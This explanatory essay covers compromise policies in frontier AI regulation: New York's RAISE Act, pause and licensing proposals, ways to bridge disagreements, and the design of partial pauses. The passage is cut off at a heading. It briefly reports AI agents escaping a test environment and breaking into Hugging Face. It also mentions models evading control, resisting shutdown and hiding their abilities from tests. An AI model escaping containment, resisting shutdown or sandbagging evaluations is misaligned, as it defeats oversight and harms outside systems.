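# Compromise policies in frontier AI regulation: what partial pauses and tiered licensing settle and what they leave open

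## What a compromise policy is and what it regulates

In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a state law on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, on condition that the legislature rewrite most of it the following year. Legislators kept a rule that developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, where Hochul had proposed 15 days. They gave up a ban on releasing unsafe models, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

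A compromise policy is a rule that the parties accept even though each would have preferred a different one and they still disagree about the risk. In AI regulation, the underlying disagreement is usually about whether advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and how soon. A compromise may lead to a settlement, in which the parties stop contesting a question and act on the answer, or to a deferral, which leaves the question to a later date, a later body or later evidence.

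### Models, compute and catastrophe

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically by adjusting them repeatedly using data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. "Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so legislators usually set a threshold for training compute instead. New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The European Union's heaviest duties begin at 10^25, a tenth of that figure. New York also has a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, and developers above both thresholds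 have extra duties. The sponsors of the RAISE Act had wanted to use computing cost instead of revenue, because an AI company can raise billions from investors while selling very little.

It is uncertain how many models exceed 10^26. In May 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found three in outside estimates by the research group Epoch AI, all from xAI or OpenAI (*Toward a Federal Framework*). But Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) also lists Anthropic among the companies that must register with New York, so the outside count is probably too low.

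Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or very large damage from an AI system, including loss of human control over it, though each law sets its own figures. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out New York's definition, which requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same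 form does not count. European rules also cover violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment, so two governments that both claim to regulate "serious" AI risk may mean rather different events.

### Licences, stop orders and pauses

Under a licensing rule, a developer may not train or release a model above some level until an authority gives permission. Under tiered licensing, duties increase in steps as the model or the company grows. None of the three state laws on frontier models, in California, New York and Illinois, requires a licence. New York's registration resembles one in that a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops or deploys a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and includes no test that the model has to pass.

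Unlike a licensing system, a stop-order system puts the burden of acting on the government. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend work on a model, or its release, after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". If the government does nothing, the model can be released, whereas under licensing it would stay in the laboratory. Two people who say they want the government to be able to block a dangerous model can therefore be asking for very different policies.

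A pause is a halt or slowdown in AI development. A partial pause applies only to certain activities, capability levels, companies or periods. For example, legislators might forbid using AI systems to develop more capable ones (called automated AI research or recursive self-improvement) but still allow ordinary AI products. A pause can also be conditional, ending when a specified event occurs, such as the creation of a regulator.

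### The range of positions

The proposal nearest to an indefinite halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would bar the release of superintelligence, with no end date, and would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The sponsors' definition of superintelligence reflects their worry. Its criteria include the ability to break into secured systems without authorisation and the ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down, and regulation after release would do little to control such a system. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, built on the proposal and would also ban recursive self-improvement.

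Others would slow AI development, or stop part of it until safeguards exist. Crowell & Moring reported on November 18, 2026, that Representative Ro Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place. The bill singles out this capability because AI systems help build the next models with little human involvement, so people may miss problems they might otherwise have caught. Khanna also co-sponsored the stricter Sanders–Casar bill. A legislator can evidently support one rule and draft a milder one, which helps make compromise possible.

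Licensing with power to block a release has had some unlikely supporters. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023. In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, described a process in which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". That is close to a licence, and the argument for it is that a check before release comes before the damage. The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary arrangement, under which companies can give the government early access to their models. In November, however, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according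 to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Supporters of transparency duties would let developers decide whether to release a model but require them to explain themselves. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, described his own version at a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, in which companies would publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wants states to act because Congress has not. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025 also makes the case for transparency and, according to CSIS, treats disclosure as a way to advance research on the safety of frontier models. On this view, governments do not yet know enough to write detailed technical rules and would learn from the published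 information.

The White House has opposed even that much at state level. On February 12, 2026, its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which then died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration's general reason is that it wants the United States to win the AI race with China and regards regulation of developers as an obstacle. Strictly, it is opposing new state rules. In March the White House asked Congress for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard, so "no new rules for model development" reflects the direction of its policy but overstates its formal position.

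The Utah letter also raises a separate disagreement about which government should write the rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the same December panel that companies need one consistent standard across the 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied, in effect, that Congress could provide one by matching the strongest state protections. Both men want a national standard, but they disagree about the duties it should impose.

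### Compromise, consensus and truce

In a consensus, everyone would choose the same rule even if they could dictate the outcome. Some frontier regulation comes close. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six US state bills, the European Union's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four common measures: developers write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess whether their models have dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the risks. Leading companies already do much of this voluntarily. CSIS calls this an emerging consensus, which seems a fair description of the agreement on publishing safety frameworks.

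Legislators in both California and New York wrote a requirement into their bills for third-party evaluators, outside bodies that test a developer's models or check its safety practices, and then removed it. Some of those who voted for the final texts had tried to require these outside checks. Illinois kept an audit requirement. CSIS describes the widely accepted measures as the "minimum common denominator" that the parties would tolerate, in other words a compromise.

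Agreement on a rule can also hide disagreement about its purpose. Someone who expects a catastrophe may want 72-hour incident reports as an early warning, while a sceptic may want them because he expects them to show that serious incidents are rare. Both can vote for the rule without changing their views on the risk.

A temporary truce settles even less, because the parties stop fighting for a fixed period without accepting the arrangement as an answer. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward a draft bill that would have displaced state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). If Congress had passed it, the argument over state power would have resumed on a known date. Fiefia objected to a clause of this kind because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and states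 would be unable to act while the technology, and possibly the risk, kept changing. A compromise can also contain a truce. For example, legislators may accept a rule on its merits but put an expiry date on one disputed clause.

A single law can also settle some questions and defer others to a later body and later evidence. In New York, the governor and the legislature have agreed that large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Governor Hochul signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026, and the state opened a registration portal in November. The two sides left the details of how the duties will work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules "as needed". From January 2028, the department must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report on incidents, along with any changes it recommends.

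The abandoned ban on unsafe releases is harder to classify as settled or open. The deal sets no date for reopening the question and creates no body to study it, so a developer could reasonably conclude that New York had considered the ban and rejected it. Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors, would probably disagree, since he said the deal had proved California's weaker law to be "merely a first step". Even the 72-hour rule is settled only between the parties who negotiated it. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets.

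### The law in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which adds independent audits, take effect at the beginning of 2027. Crowell & Moring regard the three laws as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting (Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026)). The European Union's 2024 AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but she had not released the full text as of November 29 (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Obernolte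 has not signed on to her changes. This bill and the pending Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 midterms, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and gained six governorships. Trump has vowed to veto their legislation (AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). An override takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto as an opening for light-touch regulation.

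## Finding out what the parties disagree about and choosing how to bridge it

Negotiators have to find out why each party objects before they can choose a compromise that answers the objection. Suppose two senators vote against a pause on training frontier models. One thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. The other thinks it is quite likely but expects Chinese companies to carry on regardless. If the sponsors amend the bill so that the pause starts only after a model fails a danger test, they may win over the first senator, who expects the models to pass. The second will still vote no, because the amendment doesn't stop Chinese companies from continuing.

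People disagree about frontier AI mainly over how likely and how soon a catastrophe is, how much risk is acceptable, whom to trust with power over AI, and what rivals such as China would do. Most people have a view on all four questions and may not know which one decides their vote.

### How likely, and how soon

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, tried to work out where they disagree. Narayanan thinks AI systems will have to learn many tasks inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences, so he expects them to take decades to change the world. Cotra fears that companies will use AI mainly to speed up AI research, so that outsiders see little until the systems are already very powerful.

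Cotra then asked whether Narayanan would support a pause if a randomised trial found that AI models could talk ordinary high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan said he would rather control other bottlenecks, such as by screening orders for the materials, and that he hoped earlier tests would have given warning. When she pressed him, he said he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" on three conditions: freely downloadable models would have to lag well behind the best ones, the pause would have to reduce attackers' access in practice, and the evidence from the trial would have to be compelling. Evidence could settle whether each condition was met. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about warning. He expects dangers to show up in smaller forms first, at least if people measure the right things, and she is much less sure.

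Surveys give a rough idea of how far apart people are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 percent. When the question named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, a different group of respondents gave a median of 10 percent, although that narrower event cannot be more likely. These are therefore rough estimates, and only about one in seven of the people invited took part. The same researchers split almost evenly on policy. Asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 percent chose a slower one, 38 percent a faster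 one and 27 percent the current one.

A smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), separates likelihood from timing. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics argue with each other for weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The discussion barely narrowed the gap. But when the researchers asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 and 30 percent. Many of the sceptics apparently expected serious trouble eventually but doubted it would come this century. A legislator who holds that view has no reason to accept a pause now, but might well accept a rule that takes effect later.

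The American public leans towards regulating AI. *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts from the second half of 2024. Asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 58 percent of the public and 56 percent of the experts chose "not far enough". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64 percent combines two groups that would disagree once a company claimed to have that proof. The fieldwork for these surveys ended before 2026, so a negotiator would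 want newer numbers.

### Acceptable risk, trust and rivals

Two people can both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and still want opposite policies. Will Rinehart, an economist by training, met about a dozen people from the AI safety movement and described where he and they disagreed in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024). He argues that society should be willing to bear "even large existential risks" if, for example, advanced AI reduces mortality. He draws on the economics of investment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that precaution has value because it keeps options open, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck added in 1994 that waiting also has a downside, since the returns come later or not at all. By contrast, the policy essay *Radical Optionality* argues that if governments accept that a change as large as the Industrial Revolution may come within years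 or decades, they should be willing to do virtually anything that improves the odds even slightly.

The parties also disagree about how sure one has to be before acting. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explains in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that he needs more confidence in a forecast to recommend a costly law than to make a decision about his own life. In 2024 he suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks. He still opposed SB 1047, California's first frontier safety bill, because he was unsure of the timing and nature of the threat and because a law is hard to change once it exists. The bill would have fixed its compute threshold in statute, and Ball thinks that threshold was outdated before the governor vetoed the bill. Convincing him that the danger was slightly greater would not have addressed these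 objections.

Some parties distrust the proposed remedy. They may think the danger is real and still be more afraid of a government, or a handful of companies, with the power to decide who may build AI. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", in which developers favour technologies that help people protect themselves, partly to avoid a closed and centralised future. Narayanan warned that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they took heavy-handed measures against risks nobody can quantify. Safety advocates do not always have an answer to this concern. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, a critic of an open letter on AI governance complained that its signatories, who included executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, called for new institutions "without saying who controls them".

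People who argue about rivals are forecasting whether China, or a less careful company, would stop if the leading American developers did. They are also judging whether it would be worse to lose the race or to win it with an unsafe system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains and keeps a lead in powerful AI. Someone can favor this strategy and also believe in catastrophic risk, so more evidence of danger would not necessarily persuade them to support a pause, but evidence that China was pausing might.

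The quickest way to tell these objections apart is to put a condition to the person, as Cotra did. For example, would they support the pause if a test showed this capability, if a court supervised the regulator, or if China signed the same rule? Whichever condition changes the answer is probably the one to negotiate about.

### Five ways to bridge a disagreement

The simplest method is to split the difference. If a developer wants no pause and an advocate wants six months, they settle on three. This suits disagreements about acceptable risk, provided the rule includes a quantity the parties can adjust, such as the length of a pause or the size of a fine. Neither side has to admit being wrong. But splitting the difference rewards whoever opens with the more extreme demand, and the midpoint may serve neither side's purpose. Three months may be too short to make dangerous models safe, and would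 be a needless delay if the models are harmless.

Parties who care about different things can trade one issue against another. New York's legislators and Governor Hochul made roughly this kind of bargain over the RAISE Act. Trades are useful where the problem is trust. A civil libertarian might accept mandatory testing if the regulator has to publish its decisions and a court can overturn them, and the safety advocate loses little by agreeing to those conditions. Trades can also address concerns about foreign rivals. For instance, a company might accept stricter duties at home in return for tighter export controls on chips. Trading fails when one issue outweighs all the others. An advocate who thinks that releasing a certain model could kill everyone will find very little worth accepting in exchange for its release, whether or not it is right to bargain over such a risk.

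A contingent agreement makes the terms depend on a future event that the parties predict differently. Each party accepts an obligation it doesn't expect to have to carry out. This suits disagreements about how likely or how soon a danger is, and the factual part of disagreements about rivals. It doesn't help parties who share a forecast but differ in how much risk they will accept. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, recommends that each party first describe the future it expects. The parties then negotiate what each would owe the other in each of those futures, and write the terms for both futures into the contract. *It's a Bet!* (Kray, Thompson and Lind, 2005) argues that negotiators are most likely to make contingent agreements when they thoroughly explore how to build on their differences, and less likely when their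 concern for the relationship and their accountability to others are out of balance. A legislator who answers to angry voters and has no particular wish to get along with the other side seems a good example of that imbalance.

A rule can also take advantage of the parties' different forecasts without a formal trigger. Sceptics of fast progress, for example, may accept a delay before new models can be used for AI research, because they expect to lose little by it.

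In what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, people agree on a particular rule without settling their reasons for it. According to his *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), people in a legal controversy try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges with incompatible theories of free speech can agree that a certain leaflet is protected. Worried and sceptical legislators can likewise support New York's 72-hour reporting rule for opposite reasons.

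Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, where researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, compete for attention with those who worry about far more capable future systems. They argue that the two groups' differences may be overstated and need not stop them from backing the same policies. They think the method suits disputes that nobody can resolve soon but where action is urgent, which fairly describes the argument over catastrophic risk. In a small example, Cotra and Narayanan both endorsed measures to show outsiders how AI companies use their own systems. Cotra wants to know whether a dangerous acceleration has begun, while Narayanan thinks such measures would help make progress gradual and visible.

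Stix and Maas acknowledge that the method has limits. An agreement without shared reasons is brittle, because a change in circumstances can remove one party's reason but not the other's. If five years of incident reports contain nothing serious, the sceptic will want to stop collecting them, but the advocate will not. Such an agreement may also be only a stopgap. Parties who cannot agree on particulars may settle for a vague principle, such as that AI should be "safe". This is the reverse of what Sunstein described, and it gives a regulator nothing to enforce.

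Delegation, finally, leaves the question for a body to decide later. It makes sense when the parties want roughly the same thing, lack the facts to write a detailed rule, and trust the body that will write it. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has this kind of task. But if the parties disagree about whom to trust, delegation makes things worse, because disputes about AI turn into disputes about who appoints the officials. Sometimes each side agrees to delegate only because it expects its own people to run the agency, which is also a bet, but one with no written terms for what happens to the side that loses.

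Delegation has become harder at the federal level. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended this practice, called Chevron deference, in June 2024. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, published before the ruling, explained that courts would still give an agency's view respectful consideration but would not have to follow it. Members of Congress have often ended an argument by agreeing on an ambiguous phrase and letting an agency work out the meaning. If they do this now with "catastrophic risk", a judge may well decide the meaning instead. To avoid that, they would have to say explicitly what the agency may decide, which would mean having more of the argument before they pass the law.

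### A flat pause and a conditional one

The three-month pause that came from splitting the difference delays the developer by 3 months and gives the advocate a 3-month pause. Someone might instead propose a 12-month pause that starts only if the model fails a danger test. A developer who is confident in the model might put the chance of failure at 5 percent, and would then expect a delay of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months. An advocate who puts the chance at 60 percent would expect a pause of 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 months. Both would prefer the conditional pause to the flat one by a wide margin.

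The conditional pause doesn't have to last 12 months. The developer puts the chance of failure at 5 percent, so it prefers any conditional pause shorter than 60 months, since 5 percent of that length is less than the 3 months of the flat pause. The advocate puts the chance at 60 percent, so it prefers any conditional pause longer than 5 months. Both therefore prefer any length between 5 and 60 months to the flat pause, though they can still bargain over which length to choose. This range exists only because they disagree about the chance of failure. If both put it at 25 percent, a 12-month conditional pause would be worth 3 months to each, and they would gain nothing from the condition.

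These sums count every month equally, which is doubtful. A company that stops for a year might lose its best researchers or its lead, so a 12-month pause could hurt it far more than four times as much as a 3-month one. A developer who believes the 5 percent figure should still accept unless the long pause would hurt more than 20 times as much as the short one.

The test's accuracy is a bigger problem. The figures so far assume that it catches every dangerous model. If it catches only a share of the cases the advocate expects, her gain is 7.2 months multiplied by that share. The gain falls to 3 months, no better than the flat pause, when the share is 3 ÷ 7.2, or about 42 percent. Below that share, she should take the flat pause. (One could argue that she cares only about pausing models that really are dangerous. On her own estimate, the flat pause then gives her 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 useful months,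 and the break-even share falls to 25 percent.) The developer worries instead about false alarms. If the test wrongly fails more than about 21 percent of safe models, the developer's expected delay exceeds 3 months and the flat pause is better for the company.

The plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit can limit such risks with a high-low agreement, in which they go to trial but agree beforehand on a minimum and a maximum payment. *Trial and Settlement* (Prescott, Spier and Yoon, 2014) finds that this can suit both sides when each is optimistic about the verdict, because they avoid an extreme award and can still bet on the result. A pause could have the same form: one month whatever the test shows, and 12 months in total if the model fails. The developer now expects to lose 1.55 months, roughly one more than before, and the advocate expects to gain 7.6 if the test is perfect. The offer is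 also much safer for her to accept, because she is sure of one month and the test has to catch only about 30 percent of the cases she expects for her to do better than under the flat pause.

A party's response to the offer is also informative. The Program on Negotiation points out that a party that has been truthful about its expectations should be happy to take the bet, perhaps after some adjustment. A company that publicly calls its models safe but refuses a conditional pause may privately put the chance of failure well above 5 percent, distrust the testers, or fear that a rival would overtake it during the 12 months. Each reason calls for a different amendment.

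### The trigger and the warning

A contingent agreement needs an observable trigger that neither side controls. A developer that runs the danger test can choose easy questions or stop looking early, and an advocate who writes the test can make it so strict that every model fails. Both sides have to accept the test, the pass mark and the tester before anyone knows the result, because afterwards one of them will have a strong interest in finding fault. For example, a developer that agreed to a 5 percent chance of a 12-month pause will face the full 12 months if its model fails.

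Ball's change of mind shows both the appeal of a trigger and the difficulty of writing one. When he opposed SB 1047, he said publicly that he would change his position if models became able to reflect on their reasoning, catch mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI then released o1, its first reasoning model. After trying it for a few weeks, he concluded that it met his condition, and in 2025 he supported SB 53, the bill that followed. He kept his word, but he decided for himself whether the condition had been met. Two opponents would have needed a definition of "reflect" that both would accept when a third party applied it.

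Narayanan suggested something easier to observe, the results of continual cybersecurity contests between automated systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran such a contest about a decade ago, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which the systems attacked one another and defended themselves within seconds. If attackers gained on defenders as the systems improved, he would take it as a sign that at some level of capability one should consider "where to apply the brakes". Neither developers nor their critics could easily manipulate a contest with many entrants.

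The warning also has to come before the harm. Incident reports would be a poor trigger for a pause if the first one described a catastrophe. The smallpox trial in Cotra's question is better in this respect, because researchers would run it before anyone had made smallpox.

The disagreement about warning also arises here, in a form that is hard to bet on. Someone who expects dangerous models to hide their abilities, or progress inside a company to move faster than testers can follow, thinks the test will catch few of the cases that matter. If she puts the share at 10 percent, a conditional pause would have to last more than 50 months for her to prefer it to a certain pause of three months, and in the other 90 percent of cases the harm would arrive with no pause. She will reasonably insist on restrictions that apply from the start. Narayanan replies that an argument for costly measures against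 dangers that give no warning has the same structure as one for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. Neither is likely to persuade the other, but both want better measurement, so they could agree to fund tests now and leave the pause for later.

### Waiting for the other side to come round

Even if a good deal exists, the parties may put it off. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) models two people bargaining over how to divide a fixed sum. In each round, chance decides which of them makes an offer, and the other accepts it or waits for the next round. Making offers gives a player bargaining power, and both players are optimistic about how often they will get to make them. Both also learn from seeing who has made the offers so far.

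Yildiz found that delay comes from optimism combined with learning. The players are optimistic in that together they expect more than there is to share. Each believes that events will prove him right and that the other will then accept worse terms, so each waits. If neither player will change his mind, neither has anything to wait for, and they agree at once despite their optimism. Players who do learn settle once learning has slowed too much to make further waiting worthwhile, and they may still disagree a good deal at that point.

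In the model, optimism is the amount by which the two players' probabilities of making the next offer add up to more than 1. After *t* rounds it equals Δ ÷ (*t* + *n*), where *n* measures how firm the initial beliefs are, roughly as a number of past observations, and Δ ÷ *n* is the initial optimism. Suppose each player thinks he has an 80 percent chance of making any given offer, which makes initial optimism 0.6, and money loses 1 percent of its value each round. If the beliefs are loose (*n* = 10, Δ = 6), Yildiz's formulas imply that the players agree between rounds 10 and 13, when optimism is still between 0.26 and 0.30. Optimism would take 584 rounds to become negligible. If the beliefs are ten times as firm (*n* = 100, Δ = 60), the players start with the same optimism but agree immediately.

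In AI regulation, a safety advocate may think that the next generation of models will frighten the public into supporting stricter rules, while a developer may think that it will make the fears look silly. Both then have a reason to refuse a compromise today. The model in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) is closer to this situation. A plaintiff and a defendant are each optimistic about the judge's decision, and one decisive piece of public evidence may turn up before the trial. If it does, they settle at once. Until it does, they weigh the gain they expect from the evidence against the cost of waiting for it. Moderately optimistic parties hold out until the last possible day, and very optimistic ones go to trial.

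There is some evidence that real negotiators behave like this. Vasserman and Yildiz cite a survey in which highly experienced American lawyers gave themselves a 63 percent chance, on average, of reaching their own minimum goal in a case, and 55 percent reached it. They also cite a study of civil cases in Arizona, where 70 percent settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13 percent on the day itself. The paper suggests that the parties should collect evidence early, because they will put off an agreement if they know that a lot of new information is about to arrive. A legislature could likewise order AI safety tests at the start of a negotiation.

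Yildiz's model differs from the debate over AI regulation in three ways. First, he assumes two players, whereas this debate involves companies, states, the White House, both parties in Congress and several foreign governments. The larger number probably makes delay more likely, since he notes that with more than two players even persistent optimism can cause it. Second, he assumes that each player knows what the other believes. A lobbyist may well exaggerate his confidence to get better terms, and Yildiz expects that such posturing would add to the delay. Third, both players hold their beliefs equally firmly in the model, whereas some people in this debate have held the same opinion for twenty years and others formed theirs recently.

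Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that learning is fastest at the beginning and slows down steadily, which is why the players in the model eventually settle. Each new generation of AI models may restart the learning, so the point at which nobody expects to persuade anybody may keep receding. Yildiz considers a version in which a long time passes before the players begin to learn, and finds that they agree early, before any evidence arrives, although they would refuse if they were still bargaining when it started to arrive. This would favour writing rules for a capability well before anyone can test for it. The second assumption is that the evidence comes from outside, whereas AI companies produce much of the evidence about their own models and decide how much of it to publish.

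Players in Yildiz's model also lose only time by waiting, because the model includes no chance that the disputed catastrophe happens before they agree. An advocate who believes in that chance should be less patient than those players and more willing to accept a weak rule now, which gives the developer a reason to hold out. But Yildiz's players can only divide a sum, while legislators can also bet on the evidence. A contingent agreement puts the rule into law while each side still expects to be proved right, which removes at least part of the reason to wait.

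## Designing a partial pause

The conditional pause in the worked example specified little beyond a length and a trigger. A real one has to specify what stops, above what level, for which companies and for how long. It also needs exemptions, someone to check compliance, and a condition for starting again. These choices depend on one another. For example, if a company has to stop training new models but can keep using its best existing one to automate research, it may end the pause with much of the next model already designed.

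### What stops, and for whom

A pause can stop companies from training new models, releasing them, or using them to do AI research. The best-known proposal to stop training is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, as the economist Li Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. No leading laboratory complied.

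A pause on releases is easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether a company has launched a product. But the company can still run the new model on its own computers, where some of the danger arises. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents ran on an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a ban on releases would not have prevented the break-in.

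A limit on automated AI research would still let companies train and sell models. It would be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to decide whether a programmer who asks a model to fix some code is doing AI research or maintaining the company's website.

The 2023 signatories set the level by comparison with a product, which leaves room to argue about what "more powerful" means. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a limit on training compute. They argue that tests of a model's abilities miss dangers nobody has thought to test for, whereas an authority can measure compute and apply the limit before the model exists. They cite two figures from regulatory proposals, 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a computer cluster. At full efficiency, such a cluster would finish the run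 in about 28 hours. Monthly inspections could miss the whole run, which is a good reason for their interest in chips that enforce a limit themselves, though they admit that not all of this hardware is ready. They would also adjust the limit when better algorithms let a model reach a given level of performance with fewer operations than earlier models needed.

An American law would not bind companies in China, so an obvious objection to a pause is that they would catch up. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts the American lead at four to eight months. The group nevertheless estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. It adds that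 American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so racing ahead might just let China steal more advanced models sooner. If China got close, the United States could speed up again.

If the estimate is right, this answers the objection for about a year, but nobody has tested the estimate by pausing development. A pause of several years would need China's agreement. Someone who thinks China could catch up in four months will think even the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter is too long.

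### How long, and what permits a restart

The 2023 letter proposed a pause of at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use that time to write shared safety protocols, but the restart didn't depend on finishing them. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. It set two conditions for lifting the prohibition instead of a date: broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

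The two texts differ most in their reversion point, the rule that applies if the parties fail to agree on what comes next. Under the letter, training resumes after six months unless the people who want more time win the argument again. Under the statement, the prohibition continues until developers win the argument, which they may never do. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or who would declare that one exists. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey were so evenly split over the pace of progress that a consensus could be a long way off.

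Legislators can also let developers restart once officials have completed a task, such as setting up the federal agency in the Sanders–Casar bill. The US government similarly paused funding for some virus research in 2014 while it worked out a new review policy. Tying the restart to the agency would give developers a reason to help set it up, but they could restart once it existed, whether or not it had made their models any safer.

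Critics of a short pause say that it changes nothing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees with them about 2023 but wants to slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very effectively. He compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he believes that another year or two of work on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is convenient for someone who was building frontier models in 2023, but that doesn't make it wrong. The value of a pause depends on the work people do during it, so the drafters should be able to name that work.

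### The AI Futures Project's four options

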